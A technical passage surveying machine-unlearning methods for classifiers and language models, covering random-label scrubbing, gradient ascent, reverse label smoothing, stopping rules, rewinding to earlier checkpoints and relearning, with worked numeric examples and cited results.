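Fixed random labels work worse when only a few examples are known. If five images of crossed sevens each get one of ten digits at random, the chance that at least two share a digit is about 70%. Crossed sevens look alike to the model, so it may learn to give that digit for the whole group. Redrawing the labels every epoch spreads them more evenly across the digits, since twenty epochs with five images give a hundred draws.

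The benchmark by Cadet and colleagues includes a method called Successive Random Labels, which redraws labels in this way. It draws labels from all classes at every epoch and trains on the forget set and the retain set together. On CIFAR-100, the resulting network correctly classified 55% of the forgotten images, the same as the retrained network, and 52% of the test images, compared with 55% for the retrained network. The method took a little over a quarter as long as retraining.

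Uniform guessing would have given 1% on the forgotten images, so the retained data must have kept the figure up. A short calculation shows how. Suppose the model cannot distinguish a forgotten image from some retained images that carry the old label. If the random labels have total weight $A$ and the retained look-alikes have total weight $B$, the gradients cancel at

$$p = \frac{A\,u + B\,e}{A + B}$$

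where $u$ is the uniform distribution and $e$ puts all the probability on the old label. In the four-class case, equal weights leave the old label at 0.625, and $B = 3A$ leaves it at about 0.81. Cadet and colleagues drew their forget set at random, so about nine tenths of every class stayed in the training data.

Mixing may not produce the right amount of forgetting on its own. The 300 settings tried for each method were scored partly by how close the accuracies came to those of a retrained model, and an owner who cannot retrain cannot compute that score. Successive Random Labels also ranked only in the middle of the methods compared across nine combinations of data and network.

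### An early recipe for relabelling

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves and colleagues describe a relabelling method, which they call "unlearning", that draws only wrong labels. The "amnesiac" method of the title involves no relabelling. It records the weight changes from each batch of training data and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained examples to be forgotten.

Selected examples get several relabelled copies, while the images of a whole class get only one new label each. The paper does not explain this difference, but the gradients suggest a reason. After a whole class is relabelled, no training image supports the old label. When a single image is relabelled, the retained images of its class still support the old label, and copies give the relabelled image more weight against them. Copies with different labels also keep the model from becoming fully confident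 in a wrong answer. If an image appears three times, twice as a 3 and once as a 7, the loss is lowest when the model gives 3 a probability of two thirds and 7 one third.

On CIFAR-100, relabelling reduced accuracy on the target data to a very low level within two epochs and close to zero after five. When Graves and colleagues instead continued training on only the remaining data, accuracy was still about 40% after ten epochs.

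They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in the training data. It correctly identified 97% of the selected training examples before unlearning and none after one epoch with relabelled copies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three epochs of continued training without relabelling also reduced the figure to zero. The attack detects outputs typical of training examples, so it could miss an image that the model now gets suspiciously wrong.

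### Alternatives to random labels

**Gradient ascent** keeps the old label and reverses the sign of the usual gradient, so training increases the loss on that label. In the four-class case the first step is $(0.09, -0.03, -0.03, -0.03)$, about a seventh of the step with labels from all classes. Di, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* that gradient ascent has little effect at first because the loss on well-memorised data and its gradient are both close to zero. If the old label has probability 0.999, the first step on it is 0.001.

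Gradient ascent takes larger steps as the model forgets, because the step on the old label's logit is one minus that label's probability. The step never shrinks to zero, since the loss $-\log p$ has no upper limit. The other classes gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest of them pulls ahead. If the model gives a crossed seven labelled 2 probabilities of 0.90 for 2, 0.08 for 7 and 0.02 for 3, gradient ascent raises the logit of 7 four times as much as that of 3. This happens to favour the correct digit here, but in general it leads to another confident answer. In the CIFAR-100 test by Cadet and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to 33%, but also reduced accuracy on the retained images from 98% to 34%.

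**The outputs of an untrained model** can serve as soft labels, which are lists of probabilities instead of single classes. A network with random initial weights usually spreads its probability fairly evenly. If its output for the crossed seven is $(0.27, 0.24, 0.26, 0.23)$, the first gradient is $(0.64, -0.21, -0.23, -0.20)$, close to the average gradient for labels drawn from all classes. The model can match this soft label exactly without becoming confident, and there is no noise from repeated draws.

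Yoon and colleagues compared this with scrubbing and relearning on the correctly labelled crossed sevens. A membership inference attack flagged 82.5% of the forgotten images after scrubbing and relearning, but 30.0% when the model had learned the soft labels. The attack also flagged 100% of these images for the retrained reference, which had never trained on them, so it seems to detect confident answers more than membership. With the soft labels, the signals just before the final layer were about a quarter as strong for forgotten images as for retained images, so an attacker who can inspect the network could search for inputs with weak signals.

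Bad Teacher, another method in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, also labels the forget set with the outputs of an untrained network, and it labels the retain set with those of the original model. On CIFAR-100 it forgot too little, with 68% accuracy on the forget set compared with 55% for the retrained model.

**Reverse label smoothing** is the proposal of Di and colleagues. Ordinary label smoothing makes a model less confident by moving a little of the label's probability to the other classes. With $C$ classes and a smoothing rate $\alpha$, the label becomes

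$$q = (1-\alpha)\,e + \frac{\alpha}{C}\,(1, \dots, 1)$$

For four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is $(0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025)$. Di and colleagues make $\alpha$ negative and then apply gradient ascent. With $\alpha = -0.4$ the label is $(1.3, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, which is no longer a set of probabilities, and the first step is $(0.39, -0.13, -0.13, -0.13)$, more than four times as strong as plain gradient ascent. The loss combines gradient ascent on the old label, with weight 1.3, and ordinary training on each of the three wrong labels, with weight 0.1. The method therefore partly trains on wrong labels, but doesn't draw them at random.

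Di and colleagues expect the wrong-label part of the loss to leave the model with equally low confidence in every wrong class. It would do so by itself, but in the combined loss the stronger gradient ascent cancels this effect, and the gap between two wrong classes grows exactly as fast as in plain gradient ascent. There is still no resting point, so the method depends on the retained data in the same loss and on stopping in time. The method did well in their tests. When they removed a class from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the result differed from a retrained model by an average of 2.23 percentage points across their measures of accuracy and privacy.

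*Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) gives each example to be forgotten the label of **the most similar wrong class**. The paper's argument is that an unrelated label, such as "car" for an animal, changes the weights in a very different direction from the original label and makes the model forget things it should keep. Kim and Woo did the opposite and used the least likely class.

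Any advantage of relabelling with the most similar other class has to come from the earlier layers, where similar classes share features, because the gradient on the logits is about the same size whether the new label is similar or not. For the crossed seven with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the gradient has length 1.29 with the label 7 and 1.33 with the label 3. With mislabelled data, choosing the most similar class has a simpler advantage, because that class is often the correct one.

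### Stopping too early or too late

The table shows how the probability of the old label falls in the four-class example. Each step moves the logits by exactly the gradient, and the rows for redrawn labels use the average gradient. A real network changes its logits only through its weights, so the step counts are illustrative.

| Method | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 15 steps | Resting point |
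|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels redrawn from all classes | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Labels redrawn from wrong classes | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0 |
| One wrong label, drawn once | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0, with the new label at 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.002 | None |
| Reverse smoothing, $\alpha = -0.4$ | 0.17 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | None |

If a retrained model would give the old label a probability of 0.55, the probability falls past that target in every row. With random labels drawn from all classes, it does so between the second and third steps and then falls more slowly. With gradient ascent, it reaches the target at the ninth step and is down to 0.10 three steps later, so stopping slightly late overshoots by much more.

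*FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines two errors relative to a retrained model. A method *under-forgets* an example if the probability of its true label stays clearly above the retrained model's, and *over-forgets* it if the probability falls clearly below. Yu, Zhao and colleagues argue that a method with access only to the forget set tends to over-forget because it has no natural stopping point. Training on random labels drawn from all classes does have a natural stopping point, which is uniform guessing, but a retrained model usually does better than that.

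The same method can forget too much on one dataset and too little on another. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, random labels left a classifier with 18.5% accuracy on the forget set from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where the retrained model had 25.6%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 72.4% accuracy after random labels and the retrained model had 65.9%. Gradient ascent barely lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, leaving it at 78.0%, and lowered it too far on CIFAR-10, to 58.7%.

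A fixed number of epochs is therefore a poor stopping rule. Yoon and colleagues scrub for "a few early epochs". When they had the whole forget set, accuracy on correctly labelled crossed sevens after relearning averaged 81.5%, not far from the retrained reference's 74.5%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 20 points.

The training loss is no better as a guide to when to stop. With labels redrawn from all four classes, the expected loss falls from about 2.65 to 1.39, the loss for uniform guessing, and levels off there long after the model has passed the target. With fixed labels, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the model memorises them.

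### Rewinding

Kurmanji and colleagues developed a stopping rule for SCRUB, their teacher-student method, which by design pushes the error on the forget set as high as it can. They call the rule "rewinding". The checkpoints it uses come from the unlearning run, not from the original training. It has four steps:

1. Collect a validation set of images that the model never trained on and that resemble the forget set. If the forget set contains only one class, the validation set contains only that class.
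2. Run the unlearning method to the end and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation set. This is the reference point.
4. Return to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to the reference point.

The idea is that the final model has forgotten as much as it can about the forget set. If it still classifies some validation images correctly, it must be generalising from the retained data, as a retrained model would. Its validation error therefore estimates, without any retraining, how often a retrained model would misclassify images in the forget set.

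In one test, Kurmanji and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 100 images from a single class. A membership inference attack, which would score 50% by guessing, distinguished forgotten images from unseen ones with 78.0% accuracy after SCRUB, because the error on the forgotten images was too high. Rewinding lowered this to 58.7%, close to the 54.0% for a retrained model. Rewinding changed the result in only one of the four settings in that comparison. Kurmanji and colleagues expect it to matter most when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the model can still recognise most of the class from the retained images.

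None of the four steps is specific to SCRUB, so we could use the same rule to decide when to end random-label scrubbing. But the reference error would be less reliable, because random labels also affect new images that resemble the forget set. The final model may therefore do worse on the validation images than a retrained model would. The reference error would then be too high, and rewinding would not go back far enough.

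In the few-shot case, all the known crossed sevens were in the training data, so none can go into the validation set. Someone would have to write or collect new ones, which is easy for a digit but may not be for one person's private photographs.

### Stopping example by example

Average accuracy on the forget set can look right even when the model forgets some classes too much and others too little. Yu and colleagues tested SalUn, which trains on random labels but mainly changes the weights that matter most for the forget set. When the forget set was spread evenly over the classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on it was too low, at 56.9% against 59.1% for retraining. When a few classes made up most of the forget set, accuracy was too high, at 21.8% against 19.3%. SalUn tended to under-forget the common classes and over-forget the rare ones, so no single stopping time would have suited both.

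Their remedy gives each forgotten example its own weight in the loss. They take held-out images of the same class, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the probabilities that the current model gives to the true label, and compare the example's own probability $p$ with them. In its basic form the weight is

$$1 + \operatorname{sign}(s)\tanh|s|, \qquad s = \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

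Suppose $\mu = 0.60$ and $\sigma = 0.15$. An example at 0.91 gets a weight of about 1.97, which speeds up its forgetting, while one at 0.30 gets about 0.04, which nearly stops it. In the tests on Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a version that also reacts more strongly for rare classes brought accuracy on the forget set to within 0.3 points of retraining.

This rule would fail on the mislabelled sevens. Held-out images labelled 2 are mostly genuine twos, and the model is nearly certain about those, so a crossed seven that it labels 2 with probability 0.91 would look over-forgotten before the unlearning started. The comparison has to use images that resemble the forgotten ones, not just images with the same label.

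*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate target for every example. For a forgotten example, the target is the roughly normal distribution of the labelled class's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, across many models trained without that example. For a retained example, it is the corresponding distribution across models trained with it. The method moves each example towards its target and stops when a set share of the examples, such as 95%, lie within a fixed band around their targets.

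For example, suppose models that never trained on an image give it log-odds with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7. A band of two standard deviations covers probabilities from about 0.27 to 0.86. At 0.91 the image still counts as remembered, and at 0.20 it has gone too far. (Xiao and colleagues also shift each target by a small random amount, because otherwise every run would end at the same value, which retrained models do not do.)

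The rule is precise, but estimating the distributions it needs directly takes tens of training runs. Xiao and colleagues reduce this to a single run by training two models on complementary halves of the data for part of the time and then merging them. The owner has to do this while building the model, so someone who discovers the crossed sevens later and has only the finished network can't use it.

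A stopping rule may also work only for the method it came with. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces a method for language models that monitors a "violation rate" on a held-out part of the forget set. The rate fell steadily under the new method, but it stayed near its starting value under two established methods over the same amount of training, so using it as a stopping rule would not have ended their training early.

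### What replaces the label in generated text

Text classifiers have ordinary labels, so random labels work for them as they do for image classifiers. A model that generates text predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, at every position in a passage. The label at each position is the token that actually comes next, and the classes are the whole vocabulary, often tens of thousands of tokens.

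Lin and colleagues say only that random-label training can be adapted to generative models by shifting the training target towards meaningless output. They used this approach to remove two of the four artistic styles an image generator had learned, and those two no longer appeared in its images.

The most literal version for text would replace every token in the passage to be forgotten with a random one. By the same gradient argument, the model would move towards giving every token in the vocabulary an equal probability, which is 0.002% each with 50,000 tokens. This goes much too far, because a model that never trained on the passage would still expect ordinary grammar and common words. Most of the random labels would weaken knowledge that the model should keep.

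A narrower version would randomise only the tokens that carry the unwanted information. If the passage gives a person's home town, the trainer could replace the town's name with another, randomly chosen each epoch. The model would then learn to guess among towns. Someone has to mark the relevant words, and the choice of substitutes determines what the model will say afterwards.

The stopping rule is easier to adapt to generated text than the random labels are. Xiao and colleagues replace the log-odds with the average cross-entropy loss per token, and stop training when enough passages have a loss within the range expected of a model that never trained on them.

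## Which checkpoint to start from and how to relearn

The scrubbing methods described so far all start from the original model. The alternative is to scrub an earlier checkpoint, then relearn by redoing the rest of training on only the retain set. The earlier checkpoint has had fewer training steps in which to fit the forget set.

### Why the finished model is a hard place to start

A toy problem in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that scrubbing the finished model can reproduce a retrained one. Each input has three numbers. The first, the shortcut, always predicts the label. The product of the other two also predicts the label on the retain set, but it predicts the opposite label on the forget set, and the scaling makes the two effects cancel over the full data. A model trained on everything therefore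 uses only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, however small that set is, comes to rely on the product, which the original model never learned to use.

Random labels don't produce this switch. If the forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the strength of the shortcut relative to the product settles at

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

For a forget set of 1%, this ratio is 49.5, while under retraining it goes to zero. Training on the retain set alongside the random labels gives the same result. More epochs would not help, because this is already the limit of endless training. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

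The same equations suggest that the product would grow faster from an earlier checkpoint. When training continues on retained data alone, the weights behind the product grow at a relative rate of $\varepsilon(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5. In a finished model with $p = 0.99$, the product grows fifty times more slowly, because the shortcut has left almost no error for training to correct. The construction is artificial and shows only that this can happen, not how often.

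In a real network, random labels changed the features a lot but left them further from the retrained network's than the original model's were. Dolgova and colleagues used eight methods to remove 20% of CIFAR-100 from a small image classifier, starting each from the finished model. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer on photographs of flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy and the original model 89.7%, while the network unlearned with random labels reached 75.5%, the lowest of all.

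### Checkpoints from before and after exposure

How much a checkpoint helps depends on whether it was saved before the model trained on the forget set. In single-pass training, the model sees each example once, so a checkpoint can predate the whole forget set. Relearning from there on retained data gives a model that the forget set never influenced. Scrubbing has nothing to remove at such a checkpoint and may only add noise. For example, a digit classifier that has trained on ordinary sevens but no crossed ones probably already classifies most crossed sevens as 7, as the retrained reference does. Training it on random labels for crossed sevens would make that answer less likely.

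Abdullah X built a system for this case in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025). During training, it records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete examples, it loads the latest checkpoint from before any of them were used and reruns the recorded steps, giving the deleted examples zero weight in the loss. On language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separate reference run of the same recipe bit for bit.

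The saving depends on where the deleted examples lie. In a run of 1,266 steps with a checkpoint every 250 steps, deleting 1% of the data from late in the run meant repeating 40.8% of the steps. Deleting 1% from the middle meant repeating 80.3%, and deleting a random 5% meant repeating everything. If $m$ deleted examples are scattered at random over a single pass, the expected share to repeat is about

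$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

even with a checkpoint at every step. That is half the run for one example and 95% for twenty.

In the few-shot case there is a further problem, because the owner knows only where the known examples were. Suppose the known examples are a random sample of the forget set and the training order is random. The unknown members then fall evenly, on average, into the gaps between the known ones, so the expected number that come before the first known example is

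$$\frac{|F|-|K|}{|K|+1}$$

If 300 crossed sevens are mislabelled as 2 and the owner knows of only five, the model trains on about 49 of the unknown ones before it reaches the first known one. A checkpoint saved just before that point looks clean to the owner, but the model has already trained on dozens of mislabelled sevens.

In multi-epoch training, every checkpoint after the first epoch has been trained on all the data, so it may still need scrubbing. A checkpoint from epoch 10 has been trained ten times on each crossed seven. Whether that is much better than a hundred times depends on when the network learns the fault. Hundreds of similar images with the same wrong label form a consistent pattern that a network can learn in the first few epochs. Memorising a single odd photograph may take much longer, so an early checkpoint would help more with that. Fine-tuning is a common exception,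 because the pretrained model is usually a clean checkpoint.

Large language models usually go through several stages of training on different datasets, and the order of the stages affects unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on four datasets in sequence. One was a safety dataset that taught refusals, which they placed first, second, third or last and then tried to unlearn. In the smallest Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 7.9 when the safety data had come first and by 0.18 when it had come last. Forgetting was slowest with the safety data last in 13 of 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. So a checkpoint saved just after training on the data to be forgotten seems to be a bad starting point.

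It is less clear that this applies to random labels. All three methods in the experiment directly lower the probability of the old answer. Gradient ascent starts slowly on confident answers, such as those a model has just learned, but training on random labels does not.

Yu, He and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that two models trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially under gradient ascent, so that both can't match one retrained model. If $\Delta_0$ is the initial difference between their weights, then after $t$ steps of size $\eta$

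$$\Delta_t = (I+M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{|F|}X^\top X$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs to be forgotten. With random labels the sign changes. Both models descend towards the same random targets, the targets cancel in the subtraction, and the difference is $(I-M)^t\Delta_0$. For small steps this shrinks in the directions that the forgotten inputs span and stays the same in all others. Scrubbing would therefore not amplify the effect of the training history in this setting, but it would not erase it either.

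### Rewind-to-Delete

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, provide the clearest evidence for restarting from an earlier state. Their method uses no random labels and has four steps:

1. Train for $T$ steps of gradient descent on $D$, and save the weights $w_{T-k}$, the state $k$ steps before the end.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the final weights, and use the noisy model.
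3. When a deletion request arrives, load $w_{T-k}$ and take $k$ steps on the retain set alone.
4. Add noise of the same size to the result, and use that model from then on.

The noise hides whatever difference remains between this model and a retrained one. The method satisfies the formal definition of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, if

$$\sigma = \frac{2|F|\,g\,h(k)\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{L N\varepsilon}$$

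$$h(k) = \left(\left(1+\frac{\eta L N}{N-|F|}\right)^{T-k}-1\right)(1+\eta L)^{k}$$

The proof assumes that no example's gradient is longer than $g$ and that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times any change in the weights. It also assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset and the same small step size $\eta$. It does not need a convex loss, so it can apply to neural networks.

The function $h(k)$ bounds how far the unlearned model can be from a retrained one. The first factor covers the $T-k$ steps before the checkpoint, when the forget set was still in the data and the original run drifted away from the retraining run. The second covers the $k$ steps after the restart, when both runs use the same data but the gap between them can still grow by a factor of $1+\eta L$ at each step.

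The guarantee improves very slowly with the length of the rewind. With $T = 1{,}000$ steps, $\eta L = 0.01$ and a tiny forget set, $h(k)$ is roughly $1.01^{1000} - 1.01^{k}$. Rewinding halfway reduces the required noise by only 0.7%, rewinding 90% of the way by 37%, and rewinding 99% of the way by about 91%. The bound covers the worst case, in which every early difference keeps growing until the end of training. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that the noise falls slowly, and they got usable models only at values of $\varepsilon$ so high that the guarantee meant little.

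**Recovering a checkpoint that nobody saved.** Plain gradient descent can be run backwards. Each step computes $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla f(w_t)$, where $f$ is the loss on the full training set. Going back requires the gradient at the earlier point $w_t$, which is the unknown, so a simple step uphill from $w_{t+1}$ lands in the wrong place. Mu and Klabjan instead find the earlier weights by solving

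$$w_t = \arg\min_x\left\{-f(x)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x-w_{t+1}\rVert^2\right\}$$

If $\eta < 1/L$, this problem is convex and has a single solution. For example, let $f(w) = w^2/2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. A training step takes the weight from 4 to 2. A gradient ascent step from 2 gives 3, but minimising $-x^2/2 + (x-2)^2$ gives $x = 4$, the correct earlier weight.

The calculation requires the entire original dataset, including the forget set, and involves solving one such problem for each step. Most networks train on small batches with momentum, so the owner would usually also need the batch order and the optimizer state. Someone with only a finished model and a few known examples therefore can't use this method.

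**Results.** Mu and Klabjan trained a network to classify celebrity portraits as male or female and then removed all the photographs of a few of the celebrities, between 1% and 2% of the data. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results without added noise:

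| Method | AUC on forgotten people | AUC on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Original model fine-tuned on retained data | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Rewind by 7% | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Rewind by 19% | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Rewind by 26% | 0.883 | 0.951 |
| Rewind by 37% | 0.960 | 0.978 |
| Rewind by 56% | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| Rewind by 63% | 0.887 | 0.972 |
| Rewind by 74% | 0.938 | 0.986 |
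| Retrained reference | 0.946 | 0.984 |

Fine-tuning the finished model on retained data for ten epochs changed almost nothing, while restarting from a slightly earlier checkpoint removed over half of the gap to the retrained reference. This supports starting earlier, but the trend is uneven. The drops at 26% and 63% look more like unstable training than better forgetting, because performance on test images fell too. The AUC of a membership inference attack was also uneven, at 0.573 after a 7% rewind, 0.631 after 19%, 0.518 after 37% and 0.495 after 74%, compared with 0.497 for the retrained reference.

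Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop in performance on the forgotten people as better unlearning, but some of their noisy models dropped too far compared with the retrained reference. The model with $\sigma = 0.01$ and a 74% rewind had an AUC of 0.953 on test images and 0.900 on the forgotten people, where it was well below the reference. Their other test, which predicted the length of hospital stays, can't distinguish the methods because retraining without the patients' data changed the AUC on those patients by only 0.0004.

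### What an earlier start costs

If the original training took 100 epochs, restarting at epoch 60 means 40 epochs of relearning, which takes about 40% as long as retraining from scratch. Restarting at epoch 10 takes about 90% as long. The scrubbing phase adds almost no time, because twenty epochs on five images is a hundred image presentations. Measured times also scale with the length of the rewind. Training the portrait classifier took 4.57 hours, a 19% rewind took 0.91 hours, and a 44% rewind took 2.06 hours.

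An earlier start therefore buys cleaner removal with the saving that justified unlearning in the first place. The trade is worse than the number of epochs suggests if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does. Under a common schedule, cosine decay, the rate at a fraction $x$ of the way through training is $\tfrac12(1+\cos\pi x)$ times its initial value. The share of the total learning rate that is still to come is then

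$$1 - x - \frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi}$$

| Restart at epoch | Times the model has trained on each forgotten example | Cost relative to retraining | Share of total learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 60 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 44% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

By epoch 60, the network has gone through 90% of its total learning rate, summed over the whole run, with the forget set in the training data. The remaining 40 epochs take a lot of compute and, at their original small step sizes, may not move the weights far. Raising the learning rate after the restart would let relearning change the weights more, but it would also put more of the existing knowledge at risk and depart from the original training recipe.

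Three separate deletions that each restart at epoch 60 take 20% more training than one full retraining, so an owner who expects many requests should collect them and process them together.

Checkpoints also take space. In the experiments of Abdullah X, one checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 11.1 gigabytes, so saving ten would take at least 111 gigabytes. The log of seeds, learning rates and example order took only 4.1 megabytes. If the deleted examples are private, the owner also has to delete every checkpoint saved after the model was first trained on them, because those checkpoints still carry their influence. The owner can do this after relearning and replace the old checkpoints with new ones saved during relearning.

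### What relearning needs

The checkpoint should include the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them to set each step. Combining old weights with the averages from the end of training would bring in gradients from the forget set. In multi-epoch training, the averages saved with the checkpoint also contain such gradients, and the simplest fix is to reset them to zero.

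Even the way examples are left out matters. Abdullah X compared three ways of deleting the same examples: giving them zero weight, dropping them from their batches, and packing the remaining examples into new full batches. The three produced different model weights every time. Each is a legitimate way to train without the forget set, but anyone comparing an unlearned model with a retrained reference should use the same method for both.

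Relearning from an earlier checkpoint also requires the retained data, usually for many epochs. The generated substitutes that Yoon and colleagues use could in principle train an earlier checkpoint too, but with longer relearning, the checkpoint can pick up more of the original model's mistakes from their labels. A teacher model like Kim and Woo's has the same problem.

If the real data is available but the owner knows only a few members of the forget set, the filter matters more when relearning starts from an early checkpoint. If the model restarts at epoch 60 without a filter, it trains another 40 times on every undiscovered crossed seven. Fine-tuning the finished model for a few epochs still repeats those examples, but fewer times, so it is less likely to undo the scrubbing.

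### Model State Arithmetic

Relearning for many epochs is out of the question for most large language models. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an earlier checkpoint without repeating the training that followed it. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, loads a checkpoint $w_c$ from before exposure and trains it briefly on the forget set, with the ordinary labels, to get new weights $w_1$. The difference $v_F = w_1 - w_c$ is the forget vector, an estimate of what the forget set does to a model. Training $w_c$ separately on a sample of retained data gives a retain vector $v_R$ in the same way. The method then applies both to the original model $w_o$:

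$$w_u = w_o - \alpha v_F + \beta v_R$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each vector. Earlier work computed such vectors by training the finished model further on the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this gives a poorer estimate because the finished model has already learned the data.

The method takes little compute because the amount depends on the size of the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the training data, five epochs on it and five on a retained sample of the same size equal a tenth of an epoch on the full data, or 0.1% of a 100-epoch training run.

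The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, a language model whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints, on all the authors and then removed a tenth of them. Another language model compared each answer with several candidates and picked the closest candidate. For the forgotten authors, the table shows how often this was something other than the true answer and how often it was the retrained reference's answer. For the other authors, it shows how often the model still answered acceptably.

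| Checkpoint used for the vectors | True answer gone | Matches retrained reference | Other authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| After 2,207 billion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| After 3,691 billion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| After 3,859 billion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Just before exposure, about 4,000 billion | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Finished model (earlier method) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
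| No unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

A checkpoint saved hundreds of billions of tokens before exposure worked about as well as the last one before it, and only the earliest clearly damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors. Saving checkpoints infrequently may therefore be good enough. The choice mattered even less on a benchmark where false documents had corrupted the model's knowledge of real people and other entities. Accuracy recovered from 37.6% to 45.7% with the earliest checkpoint and 47.8% with the latest, compared with 49.8% for a model that had never trained on the false documents.

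The retrained reference's own score of 0.99 is a harsh standard for the middle column, which looks poor beside it. The reference generates answers about authors it wasn't trained on, so those answers have no basis in its training data, and a second retrained model could well give different ones. The tuning is a more serious worry, because the validation score that Rezaei and colleagues used to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on TOFU depends partly on matching the retrained reference, which an owner who can't retrain does not have.

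Checkpoints saved after the model had first seen the data to be forgotten did worse. In one experiment, a smaller model trained on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again. Vectors from the two checkpoints before this training removed the true answer for about 75% of questions, compared with 67% for vectors from the three later checkpoints. A statistical test also easily distinguished the models produced with the later checkpoints from the retrained reference. The checkpoint should therefore predate the *first* exposure, which rules out nearly every checkpoint from multi-epoch training.

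### Scrubbing an early checkpoint

No published study appears to combine random-label scrubbing with an earlier starting checkpoint, so the evidence for the combination comes from studies of its parts. Yoon and colleagues, Kim and Woo, and Cadet and colleagues all apply their new labels to the finished model. So does the random-label method in *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which compares unlearning methods for correcting wrong labels. Rewind-to-Delete starts from an earlier checkpoint but has no scrubbing phase.

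The closest experiment, by Rezaei and colleagues, gave discouraging results. They ran five other forgetting methods on two checkpoints saved before the model saw the data to be forgotten, then added a tuned multiple of each resulting weight change to the finished model. In all ten cases, the model kept less of its knowledge of the other TOFU authors than when the same method ran directly on the finished model. With NPO, a tempered form of gradient ascent, the score for this knowledge was 0.92 when the method ran on the finished model, 0.53 with the earlier checkpoint and 0.71 with the later one. With UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, the score was 0.89 on the finished model and 0.39 with either checkpoint.

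These checkpoints probably contained nothing to forget, so the methods mostly recorded changes that damage a model. That fits the expectation that scrubbing is useless or harmful before the model has seen the forget set. The result is weak evidence about multi-epoch training, where the checkpoint has already learned the forget set. Also, none of the five methods used random labels or relearned from the checkpoint.

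In the multi-epoch case, scrubbing and rewinding to an earlier checkpoint may partly substitute for each other. When Yoon and colleagues relearned from the finished model without scrubbing, it forgot almost nothing, so random labels made a large difference. The rewound portrait classifier came close to the retrained reference without any random labels. Starting earlier could therefore reduce the need for scrubbing, and scrubbing could make it sufficient to start from a later checkpoint, which takes less compute. Testing this would require restarting the same training run from several epochs, with and without scrubbing, and comparing each result with the retrained reference at equal compute.

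## Whether scrubbing a few examples removes the rest

A model computes similar features for all crossed sevens, so scrubbing five of them may also change its answer on the others. Relearning on all the data except those five works against this, because the undiscovered ones are still there, labeled 2.

### How relearning brings the fault back

Suppose 300 crossed sevens are labeled 2 and the owner has found five of them. The original model is almost certain that a crossed seven is a 2. If the random labels are drawn from all ten digits, each known image pushes the logit of 2 down by about 0.9 on average, so the five together push it down by about 4.5 per epoch. The push weakens as the probability of 2 falls, so the total over twenty epochs is less than 90.

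Suppose that scrubbing works perfectly and spreads to the whole group, so that the model gives 2 a probability of 0.1 for every crossed seven. When relearning starts, each of the 295 undiscovered images pushes the logit for 2 back up by 0.9, or about 266 per epoch, which is 59 times the initial push from scrubbing. This calculation assumes that the model can't tell crossed sevens apart, and it ignores the ordinary sevens, which push the logit down. Even so, a single epoch of relearning could plausibly undo the scrubbing.

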